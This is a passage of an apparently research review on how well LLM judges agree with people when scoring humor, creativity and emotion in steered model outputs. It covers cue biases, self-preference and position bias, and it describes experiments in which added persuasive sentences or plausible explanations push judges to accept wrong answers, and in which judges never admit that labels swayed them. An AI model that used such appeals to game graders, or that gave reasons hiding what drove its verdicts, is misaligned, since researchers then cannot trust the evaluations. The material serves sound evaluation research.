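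The newest judges in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-plus, though later models have since overtaken all four. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 200 responses to scenarios about the future, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance. Each response identifies problems, proposes solutions and develops one solution into a plan. Two human experts had scored the responses on 20 dimensions.

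When the judges scored the responses directly, their average agreement with the experts was 0.24 on weighted kappa. Wang and colleagues then had one model read each response step by step and write notes on every dimension, and the judge scored only the notes. Average agreement rose to 0.64, and agreement on the originality of proposed solutions rose from 0.32 to 0.70.

| Procedure | Agreement with experts |
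|---|---|
| Notes first, then a separate judge | 0.64 |
| The same, but without a memory of earlier steps | 0.49 |
| Direct scoring | 0.24 |
| One model writes the notes and the scores together | 0.21 |
| Notes on all six steps written in one pass | 0.01 |

Writing notes did not help when the same model also gave the scores, so hiding the original response from the judge may be important to the improvement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.84, but calibrating their scores probably raised that figure.

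Most steering studies use direct scores, so 0.24 is more relevant to them than 0.64. The two-stage method might also suit humor less well, because notes can record that a reply contains a pun and stays on topic but may lose the joke's timing and wording. The four judges gave nearly identical results under this method, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because they all read notes written by the same model.

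Wang and colleagues also tried direct scoring on uses for everyday objects, and agreement on originality was 0.27. The older GPT-4.1 had passed the alternative annotator test on the same task. The two studies used different answers, raters, prompts and statistics, any of which could explain the difference. A good result on a task in one study therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

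### Jokes that answer the wrong question

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny response to a topic. For "A taxi driver who has awakened", one response is "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took topics from two Oogiri websites and assembled eight responses for each. Three came from the site: the one with the most votes, one with an average number, and the one with the fewest. Three more were jokes by language models, one was a deliberately serious answer, and one was a top-voted joke from an unrelated topic.

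Four native Japanese speakers rated each response from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and five other qualities. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same. Across all responses, the judges' funniness scores correlated with people's at 0.22, 0.17 and 0.27. The averages are more informative:

| Response | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
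| Average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Joke from another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People rated the misplaced jokes as the least funny, below the serious answers. The automated judges rated them almost as highly as real attempts, and Gemini put them above the responses with the fewest votes. All three judges could tell jokes from serious answers but barely distinguished good jokes from bad ones.

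With this combination, automated judges could report a large success when steering makes text less funny to people, and almost no change when it makes text funnier. Suppose a vector turned serious answers into jokes that didn't fit the question. Going by these averages, people's funniness ratings would fall by 0.30 points, while the judges' would rise by 0.85 to 1.96 points. A real improvement, from the least to the most popular human responses, raised people's ratings by 1.33 points but the judges' by only 0.13 to 0.25.

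The comparison is limited because misplaced jokes are an extreme case, and a steered model's jokes would usually have some connection to the question. The misplaced jokes had also won votes in their original setting, so a judge that ignored the topic might have been responding to real wit and not just to the style of a joke. Ignoring the topic would still be a serious fault in a judge of replies to questions.

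### Choosing the funniest card

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a prompt by picking the funniest of several cards. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used 4,947 rounds from an online version in which one player chose among ten cards. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) chose from the same cards twice, with the cards in a different random order each time.

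The models picked the player's card in 13 to 18 percent of rounds, compared with the 10 percent expected from random choice. Any two models agreed with each other in 21 to 45 percent of rounds. Fettach and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a sense of humor that differs from people's.

Agreement among models doesn't establish that by itself. If players' tastes varied so much that the most popular card in each round won only 20 percent of the time, models that always picked that card would agree with each other in every round but with the player in only 20 percent of rounds. Models can therefore have low agreement with individual players and still be excellent at predicting which card is most popular.

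The comparison with a simple baseline is stronger evidence. A rule that chose cards by their general popularity, without reading the prompt, matched the player's choice in 19.1 percent of rounds, more often than any model did. The rule had the advantage of data on what players choose, but a good judge of humor who read the prompt should have been able to compete with it.

Some of the models' choices had little to do with the joke. DeepSeek favored the third card in the list and Grok the last. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and bodily functions in 31 to 40 percent of their picks, compared with 21 percent for players. A statistical model given only each card's position and topic, and not the prompt, predicted 36 percent of Grok's choices and 17 percent of GPT-5.2's. Position bias can affect any steering study in which a judge compares a steered reply with an unsteered one,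 though it can't affect a trait score for a single reply.

Small samples make other results on humor hard to interpret. In *HumorGen*, a judge matched the human consensus on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 70 percent, so the judge may be no better than a coin flip, or it may predict the human consensus fairly well. The chance level also depends on whether ties are allowed. It is 50 percent if every pair must have a winner, but only a third if the judge picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie".

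### What judges notice and how much it counts

A judge could fail to see that a joke is off topic, or it could see this and not care. These faults need different remedies. Suppose that people's overall rating is a weighted sum of qualities such as novelty and relevance. Let xᵢ be their rating of quality i and wᵢ its weight, and let x̂ᵢ and ŵᵢ be the judge's versions. The judge's error is then

Σ ŵᵢx̂ᵢ − Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σ wᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)x̂ᵢ

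The first sum on the right is the error from misperceiving the qualities, and the second is the error from weighting them differently.

The Oogiri judges seem to have made both kinds of error. For the misplaced jokes, people's ratings averaged 0.94 for relevance and 0.73 for empathy (how relatable the response was), while GPT-4.1's averaged 2.62 and 2.08. GPT-4.1 did rate these jokes as less relevant than any others, so it detected the problem but greatly underestimated it.

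The qualities associated with high ratings also appear to differ between people and automated judges. Among people, funniness correlated most strongly with empathy, while for all three judges it correlated most strongly with novelty. A joke from another topic is bound to look novel. Tutone and colleagues found a similar contrast in their stories. People's creativity ratings correlated with novelty, originality, surprise and value, but the judge's correlated mainly with elaboration and not with surprise.

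These correlations are only a rough guide to the weights, because the qualities overlap. A judge that gives a response one high score may raise its other scores too. Tutone and colleagues saw signs of this in early tests and switched to a separate request for each dimension, whereas the Oogiri judges gave all six scores in one reply.

A researcher could correct the judge's weighting by collecting some human ratings, estimating people's weights and applying them to the judge's scores for each quality. This might help somewhat in Oogiri, where GPT-4.1 agreed with people more on novelty (0.36), clarity (0.38) and relevance (0.44) than on funniness (0.22). But reweighting can't recover information missing from the judge's scores, and weights estimated on ordinary jokes might not apply to steered ones.

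### Texts, averages and raters

Studies disagree partly because the range of quality in their texts differs. Among only the most popular Oogiri responses, the correlation between the judges' funniness scores and people's ranged from −0.04 to 0.06. Correlations usually shrink when texts are similar in quality, and having only four raters per response makes people's scores noisy. But these two factors don't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1's intelligence scores for the same responses correlated with people's at 0.41, even though people's intelligence ratings varied only slightly more than their funniness ratings.

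How well judges agree with people also depends on whether researchers correlate scores for single texts or compare averages. People found Gemini's jokes the funniest, followed by GPT-4.1's and then Claude's, and all three automated judges ranked the models in the same order. But within any one model's jokes, the correlation between the judges' scores and people's was only −0.07 to 0.15. Random errors cancel in the averages, as they did when two judges compared methods of steering climate answers.

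Three models are too few to prove much, since a random order would be right one time in six. But the pattern explains how two researchers can both be accurate when one reports that a judge ranks models well and the other reports that it is nearly useless. Averaging would not help with the misplaced jokes, because the judges overrated them as a group.

How well an automated judge agrees with people can also depend on who the raters are. Poets and students disagreed sharply about the same haiku, so a judge that closely matched one group would have matched the other poorly. For this reason, agreement with conference reviewers, Italian volunteers, computer scientists and Japanese crowdworkers can't be placed on one scale of judge quality.

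### When people disagree as well

In several of these studies, a low correlation between automated judges and people may be the best that anyone could achieve, because people also disagree with each other about humor and creativity. In the card game, only one player saw each set of cards, so nobody knows how often a second player would have made the same choice.

A fair comparison gives the automated judge and a person the same task. Researchers often compare a judge's correlation with a panel's average to the correlation between two individuals, which favors the judge because an average is less noisy. In the haiku study, two poets' ratings correlated at about 0.33 on average. At that level of agreement, one more poet would correlate with the average of the original ten at about 0.52. A judge that correlated with that average at 0.45 would appear to beat human agreement while doing worse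 than another poet.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of uses for objects in which an automated judge's agreement with people was 0.49, higher than the 0.39 agreement between people. These figures show that the judge outperformed a person only if both measure agreement with individual raters. The alternative annotator test avoids this problem by measuring how well the judge and a person each agree with the same remaining raters.

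The Oogiri data also provide a direct check on whether people share a sense of what is funny, because the votes came from website users and the ratings from a separate group of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings followed the same order as the votes, with wide gaps, falling from 2.56 to 1.23. The two groups agreed clearly on the averages even though people disagreed about individual jokes. The automated judges found only a small fraction of the difference the crowdworkers did.

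Even a judge that is good enough to replace one human rater may not be good enough to measure the effect of steering. Suppose a person's ratings randomly miss the panel's true average by about one point in either direction, while a judge rates unsteered replies exactly right but every steered reply half a point too high. The judge would be closer than the person on every unsteered reply and about 62 percent of steered ones, so it would easily pass the alternative annotator test. But if the person's errors are independent, the error in their average rating over 400 steered replies would be only about 0.05 points. The judge's average would still be 0.5 points too high, and the researcher would report that difference as an effect of steering.

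## Experiments that change surface cues and hold the content fixed

Comparing a judge's scores with people's ratings can reveal errors but not their causes. If a judge gives high scores to jokes with exclamation marks, it may be responding to the punctuation, or people who use exclamation marks may write better jokes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can make two versions of a text that differ in only one cue and have the same judge score both. Any difference in scores beyond the judge's random variation must come from the cue.

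### Labels on identical text

The cleanest experiments change only what the judge is told about the text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In the prompt, they assigned made-up dates to the texts in each pair, 2025 to one and 1950 to the other, and then ran every pair again with the dates swapped.

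GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72 percent of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42 percent when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. The shift was 16 points for stories. Pairs that flipped in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, so the share of verdicts that changed may be larger.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and more labels. For stories, the shifts toward the favored label were, in percentage points:

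| Judge | New over old | Human over AI author | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |

Labels stating the author's gender shifted choices by at most six points, in no consistent direction. Averaged over all the labels, shifts were somewhat larger for stories (about 23 points) than for factual answers (18 points).

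The judges also gave a short reason for each verdict. They mentioned the label in about 10 percent of their reasons for factual answers and 2 percent for stories. Changing the date shifted Claude-3-Haiku's choice of story by 71 points, yet it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Asking a judge to explain a high humor score is therefore a poor way to find out whether surface markers produced it.

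A date can be a sensible clue to the quality of a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be outdated, but there is less reason to judge a story by its date. Labels sway people too, as shown by undergraduates' ratings of collages with false ages. Steering researchers can hide which replies were steered, but not cues that are part of the text.

### Padding and formatting

Length is harder to study than a label because longer answers are often better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, an answer appeared beside a version that a language model had expanded to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In another 25, a thorough answer appeared beside a copy cut to about 40 percent of its length. A judge choosing by length alone would pick the longer answer in both sets, while a judge choosing by content would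 pick it only if the shorter one had lost content.

Soumik also compared plain-prose answers with markdown versions of the same content that had headings, bold type and bullet points. Each score below is the share of verdicts favoring the padded or formatted version minus the share favoring the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Padding | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
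| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one at least 88 percent of the time. The Llama and Gemini judges could therefore detect missing content, but they also favored padding. Claude's apparent preference for brevity is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

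Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so a judge's preference for markdown is an error only if readers don't share it. To check whether they do, two people compared 30 of the markdown pairs. They preferred markdown 57 percent of the time, while four of the judges preferred it on 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. GPT-4o preferred it on 53 percent, close to the human figure. Two raters and 30 pairs are a small sample.

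Studies disagree about how much length biases LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, though it cautions that this result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longer of two news summaries won 74 percent of decided comparisons. When every summary was held to a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won only 57 percent. Part of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts. Length bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a steering researcher needs to test for it directly.

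### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence such as "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution." The added sentences used seven kinds of appeal, none of which made the mathematics more correct.

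The headline score increase of up to 8 percent is the largest result for any one judge on any one benchmark (GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition problems). Hwang and colleagues also give an average for each kind of appeal, but only over cases in which the score rose. By that method, the strongest appeal, which suggested that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, raised scores by an average of 3.55 percent. Including every case for the four judges with detailed results lowers that average to about 3.2 percent, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. Appeals to pity averaged a gain of 0.89 percent in the cases where they raised scores, but across all cases they lowered scores by about 1 percent.

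Some judges penalized these appeals. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six benchmarks when the solution claimed that most people agreed with it. But combining two appeals could raise scores more than using one, and it raised another judge's scores by as much as 10.6 percent.

### A lower threshold or poorer judgment

The last of these experiments used multimodal judges, which take images as well as text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 180 questions about images, each with one proposed answer, of which 84 were correct and 96 were wrong. Fourteen judges accepted or rejected each answer, both on its own and with a supporting explanation.

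Attaching a plain explanation to each answer lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4 to 29.7 percent, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

These changes could mean that the judges became worse at telling right from wrong, or that they became more willing to accept anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is correct, and that the judge accepts any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct answers give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between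 them. Both can be calculated from rejection rates:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means a more lenient judge. Applying the formulas to the average rates gives:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
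|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges became more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they calculated both measures for each judge before averaging; c fell by 0.39 and d′ did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

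Two controls suggest that the explanation's content mattered. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. The effect also varied by judge. Open models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often, while two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often.

A shift in a judge's threshold can distort the results of a steering experiment as much as poorer judgment can. Suppose exclamation marks lower the judge's threshold for calling a reply funny, and steering adds them. The judge then applies a more lenient standard to steered replies than to unsteered ones. Measuring its agreement with people on the steered replies alone would not reveal this difference.

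### Self-preference and position

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may favor its own writing, or it may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge without self-preference should choose the two answers equally often. They reproduced four earlier studies with this control and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, though, Gemma 2 9B still favored its own inferior answers over other models' inferior answers by 22.9 points.

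In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two other language models had scored as nearly equal. Across 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased toward their own answers than less capable ones, and some were more biased. The simplest precaution is to use a judge other than the model being steered.

Position effects depend on how close the choice is and whether the judge can declare a tie. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 when the two answers were identical and ties were allowed. When Zarei and colleagues required four judges to choose between similar summaries, swapping their order reversed 24 to 53 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge and prompt layout. In seven of eight setups, judges favored whichever summary was next to the article.

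### Which remedies worked

| Remedy | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow ties and write notes on each quality first (Zarei and colleagues) | Order of texts | Inconsistent verdicts down 44–65% |
| Judge one quality at a time (Yang and colleagues) | Self-preference | Down 31.5% on average |
| Reason step by step (Soumik) | Markdown | Bias down from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 |
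| Tell the judge to decide conservatively (Cai and colleagues) | Plausible explanations | Rejection of wrong answers up 25% in relative terms |
| Have the judge answer the question first (Cai and colleagues) | Plausible explanations | Rejection of wrong answers up 13% in relative terms |

Reasoning also made a small judge, Qwen 3 4B, more consistent when one answer was padded. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had a model make the worse of two answers wordier. The judge's consistency was 73.9 percent without reasoning and 83.5 percent with it. But Hwang and colleagues found that reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasive phrases, because the judge worked the appeals into its justification. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others.

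Several of these gains come with drawbacks. Under the tie-and-notes method, judges picked the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons, and most of the rest became ties. Conservative instructions raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but slightly lowered another's.

A remedy can also make a judge agree more with people without making it rely less on surface cues. Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and swapping the order of the two answers. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, but its bias toward markdown went from 0.68 to 0.73. A steering researcher who chose the method for its better agreement would still have a judge that strongly favored formatting.

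### A two-by-two test for humor

To test a judge of humor, a researcher can write each reply in four versions, crossing the trait (funny or unfunny) with its markers (present or absent). The cactus reply can supply an example, with invented judge scores:

| Version | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Funny, with markers | Every two or three weeks!!! It is one of the few relationships that improves when you forget about it! Ba-dum-tss! | 80 |
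| Funny, without markers | Every two or three weeks. It is one of the few relationships that improves when you forget about it. | 55 |
| Unfunny, with markers | Every two or three weeks!!! It is one of the few houseplants that improves when you forget about it! Ba-dum-tss! | 60 |
| Unfunny, without markers | Every two or three weeks. It is one of the few houseplants that improves when you forget about it. | 20 |

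Changing "relationships" to "houseplants" removes the joke and keeps nearly everything else. The trait effect is the average gain from being funny:

((80 − 60) + (55 − 20)) / 2 = 27.5

The marker effect is the average gain from adding markers:

((80 − 55) + (60 − 20)) / 2 = 32.5

This judge's scores depend more on markers than on the joke, and it scores the unfunny reply with a drum roll above the funny reply without one. The joke adds 35 points in plain text but only 20 when markers are present, so the judge is less sensitive to humor in the kind of text a marker-heavy vector produces.

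The test needs many jokes, since one would prove little, and it should compare versions of the same joke. The same design works for other traits. For honesty, the researcher could write true and false answers, each with and without phrases such as "to be completely honest". The image experiment nearly follows this design, except that its right and wrong answers belonged to different questions. Being correct raised the judges' acceptance rate by about 18 points, and a plain explanation raised it by about 12.

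The unfunny version with markers is especially informative because it shows what the judge rewards when the trait is missing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports a more extreme test for creativity, which scrambled the order of a story's words. One judge chose the scrambled version as more creative than the original 87 percent of the time. The scrambled text is no longer a story, so this judge could not have been measuring creativity in any useful sense.

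### When delivery is part of the joke

The main difficulty with this test is that delivery is partly what makes a joke funny. Removing a comedian's pause can ruin a joke, even though the pause has no meaning of its own. *HumorRank* (2026) uses a judging scheme that lists mechanisms such as incongruity and wordplay separately from delivery. This separation is useful for planning the four versions, but mechanism and delivery interact. In *HumorGen* (2026), a judge credited the position of the punchline in 96.1 percent of winning jokes and conciseness in 72.0 percent. The features the judge cited may not be what drove its choice, but both plausibly matter to people too. Adding a drum roll changes both, because it makes the joke longer and moves the punchline away from the end.

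Markers can also change what a text means. Participants in *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a study of emotion in online messages, read exclamation marks and stretched-out letters as excitement, but could read too many of them as sarcasm. An "unfunny" reply with three exclamation marks might therefore amuse people as a parody of bad comedy.

Researchers who restyle text for other purposes ask people to check that the content is unchanged. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), human raters compared 320 pairs of research ideas before and after restyling and judged that 93.1 percent kept the same scientific substance. Jokes would probably survive restyling less often, because their effect depends more on exact wording.

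Having people rate all four versions addresses both problems. It checks that the funny versions are funny and the unfunny ones aren't, and it measures how much the markers add for readers. Suppose readers' average amusement ratings, in the same order as the table, are 75, 55, 35 and 20 (also invented). Their trait effect is then 37.5 and their marker effect is 17.5. Readers respond to the markers less than half as much as to the joke, while the judge responds to them about 1.2 times as much. Comparing these ratios is safer than comparing the raw effects, because people and judges may use the scale differently. If the two ratios matched, the judge would reflect readers' taste.

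### From a fallible judge to a particular vector

Experiments with planted cues can show that a judge can be misled, but not that a given steering vector misled it. Even if planted cues strongly affect a judge's scores, the judge can still score a vector's outputs correctly if the vector doesn't add those cues. Researchers may also plant many more cues than steering adds.

To check whether a steering gain depends on surface markers such as drum rolls and exclamation marks, a researcher could count the markers in steered and unsteered replies, or remove them from the steered replies and have the judge score the replies again. If steering raised the score from 20 to 60 and removing the markers brought it down to 25, most of the gain depended on them. People would still need to rate the edited replies to check that the editing hadn't spoiled any jokes.

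This works only for markers the researcher thought to look for. A humor vector may also add stock phrases, a chatty opening or a certain sentence rhythm, and a judge whose scores are unaffected by exclamation marks might still give higher scores for any of these. Results for one judge also may not hold for another, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on markdown. Most of the judges in these experiments are older than the best current models, but many steering studies use judges that are just as old, such as GPT-4.1-mini.

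## Human ratings of steered text

People have to read the steered model's output to find out whether a judge misjudged a particular vector's effect. Diallo and colleagues describe their January 2026 study as the first human evaluation of activation steering. It covers emotions rather than humor, but it includes human ratings and classifier scores for the same texts, at steering strengths from zero to the point where the text becomes incoherent.

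### Six emotions at eight strengths

Diallo and colleagues built a vector for each of six emotions from about 54,000 labeled Reddit comments. They added each vector at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B while it answered 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a family's typical day in the 1980s. They tested steering strengths from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and went no higher because stronger steering had often ruined the text in early tests.

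Each of the 190 participants, all native English speakers, read the 48 texts for one prompt in random order. They rated every text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. The instructions were to rate the emotions the text conveyed, not the ones they felt. For humor, the equivalent would be rating whether a reply comes across as humorous, which is easier to achieve than amusing the reader.

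| Target emotion | People, no steering (0–7) | People, strength 0.35 (0–7) | Classifier, strength 0.35 (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | About 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.2 at most |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | Little or no change |

People saw more of the target emotion in five of six cases. The exception was surprise, for which ratings did not rise at any steering strength. Ratings of joy, sadness and anger peaked at a strength of 0.30 and then declined.

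At zero strength the text is the same whatever the target emotion, so every participant rated one unsteered text six times, which provides an incidental check on noise. Average ratings of anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness differed by at most 0.23 points between the six copies, so a rise of four points is much too large to be noise.

### Where the classifier and the readers parted

The classifier was a small language model that other researchers had trained to recognize emotions, with a reported accuracy of 66 percent. Its scores for disgust, fear and joy came close to the maximum of 1, while people's average ratings never reached 5 out of 7. Diallo and colleagues suggest that people avoid the top of the scale. Another, simpler reason is that the classifier divides a probability of 1 among the emotions. A score of 0.95 for disgust means that it assigns a 95 percent probability to disgust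 being the emotion expressed, and the text could still express it mildly.

Dividing a fixed total among emotions also means that one can rise only if others fall. Human raters had no such constraint, and they reported mixtures of emotions. In text steered toward anger, their anger ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10, their disgust ratings from 0.70 to 2.68, and their sadness ratings from 1.24 to a peak of 1.98.

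The classifier detected the disgust in anger-steered text, with its disgust score rising from 0.2 to just over 0.5, although the paper elsewhere describes scores for unintended emotions as largely stable or falling. It mostly missed the anger. A researcher who looked only at the anger score would have concluded that the anger vector barely worked, but readers would have disagreed.

One example shows why readers might see several emotions. In the unsteered story, the 1980s family has bacon for breakfast and plays board games after dinner. With the anger vector at 0.2, the children are "forced to wear the same clothes every day", the mother does all the washing by hand, and the father drinks beer in front of the television, but nobody loses their temper. The vector changed the events as well as the tone, and a reader could reasonably call the result sad.

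### Two figures in the abstract

The abstract reports "strong alignment between human and model-based quality ratings", with a mean correlation of 0.776, and concludes that automatic scoring can be used in place of people's judgments of quality. But in the body of the paper, this figure measures agreement on emotion, not quality. It is the mean of six correlations, one per emotion, between people's ratings of the target emotion and the classifier's scores. Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one average per steering strength, rather than from individual texts.

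Averages like these will correlate highly whenever both measures rise with steering strength, which is a very easy test to pass. Imagine a judge that never reads the text and simply reports the strength that the experimenter used. Its correlations with people's ratings, worked out here from the published averages, are about as good as the classifier's, and much better for anger:

| Target emotion | Classifier | Steering strength alone |
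|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fear | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Joy | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Anger | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The classifier may well agree with people about single texts, but these correlations can't show that it does.

The abstract also reports that moderate steering had its "strongest effects" on disgust (0.616) and fear (0.540). These numbers are partial eta squared for the target emotion. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the error. A value of 0.616 means that disgust ratings depended heavily on which of the six vectors was used, averaged over all strengths. Joy has a slightly higher value than disgust, at 0.618. For steering strength, the values are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

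The values for strength aren't ideal either, because they average over all six vectors, and only one of those was supposed to increase disgust. The relevant value is the interaction, which reflects whether disgust ratings, for example, changed differently with strength under the disgust vector than under the other five. It was 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear and 0.013 for surprise. The main finding holds up, but the effects are considerably smaller than the abstract suggests.

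### The cost in comprehensibility

Readers found the text about as easy to understand as before up to a strength of roughly 0.15, and harder after that. The disgust vector did the most damage of the three whose ratings are shown in full:

| Steering strength | Disgust | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 |
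| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 |

Only 30 percent of the increase in disgust had occurred by a steering strength of 0.15, so the headline disgust rating of 4.86 comes from text that people struggled to follow. A strength of 0.25 looks like a better compromise, since it produces 92 percent of the increase and lowers comprehensibility by 1.2 points. Going further lowers comprehensibility by almost two more points and adds very little disgust. Steering toward anger and fear reduced comprehensibility less, leaving it at about 4.1 at the highest strength.

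The language model that wrote the texts also scored their comprehensibility, and its scores began to fall at about the same steering strength as people's ratings. This gives some support for using coherence scores to catch broken text, though the paper gives no correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings.

### Pairs from opposite ends of the scale

Most steering studies have a few people check a sample of the judge's scores instead of recruiting 190 readers. These studies report good agreement and rely on the judge for everything else. The value of this check depends mainly on which texts are in the sample.

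Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared two people's judgments with GPT-4.1-mini's on pairs of texts in which the model had scored one text below 20 for a trait and the other above 70. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement. For the trait "evil", the two people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 28 and 29 of 30 pairs. Humor had the lowest agreement of the four traits, at 26 of 30 pairs for one person and 79 of 92 for the other, or about 86 percent.

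Texts this far apart are easy to rank. Suppose a judge scores texts on a 100-point scale, and each score has a large random error (standard deviation 20 points). The judge will rank two texts correctly 98 percent of the time if their true values differ by 60 points, but only 64 percent of the time if they differ by 10 points and 57 percent if they differ by 5. A judge can therefore reach more than 90 percent agreement on extreme pairs and still be nearly useless for detecting small differences.

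Steered answers in that study often had humor scores in the part of the scale that the pairs did not cover. Two printed examples from early in the model's training score 39.6 and 38.5. The second answers a question about the history of the internet with a story about a well-known troll named Squid who sets up a website called "Squid's Playhouse". A reader might rate that answer 10 or 60, and the check on extreme pairs does not help decide between those ratings.

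By the end of pretraining, the humor vector raised the model's average humor score by 5.25 points, about a tenth of the smallest gap between the texts in any validated pair. However, a few large jumps could produce a similar average increase. If one reply in twenty went from 0 to 100, the mean would rise by 5 points, and the extreme pairs would be relevant. Checking for such jumps would require the distribution of scores.

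Testing a judge on extreme pairs also can't show whether it responds to the trait or only to its surface markers. A text that scores above 70 for humor probably has both jokes and a playful tone, and a text below 20 has neither, so a judge that responded only to tone would rank them in the same order as people do. The judges of Japanese comedy responses, which could tell jokes from serious answers but could barely tell good jokes from bad ones, would probably have passed this check.

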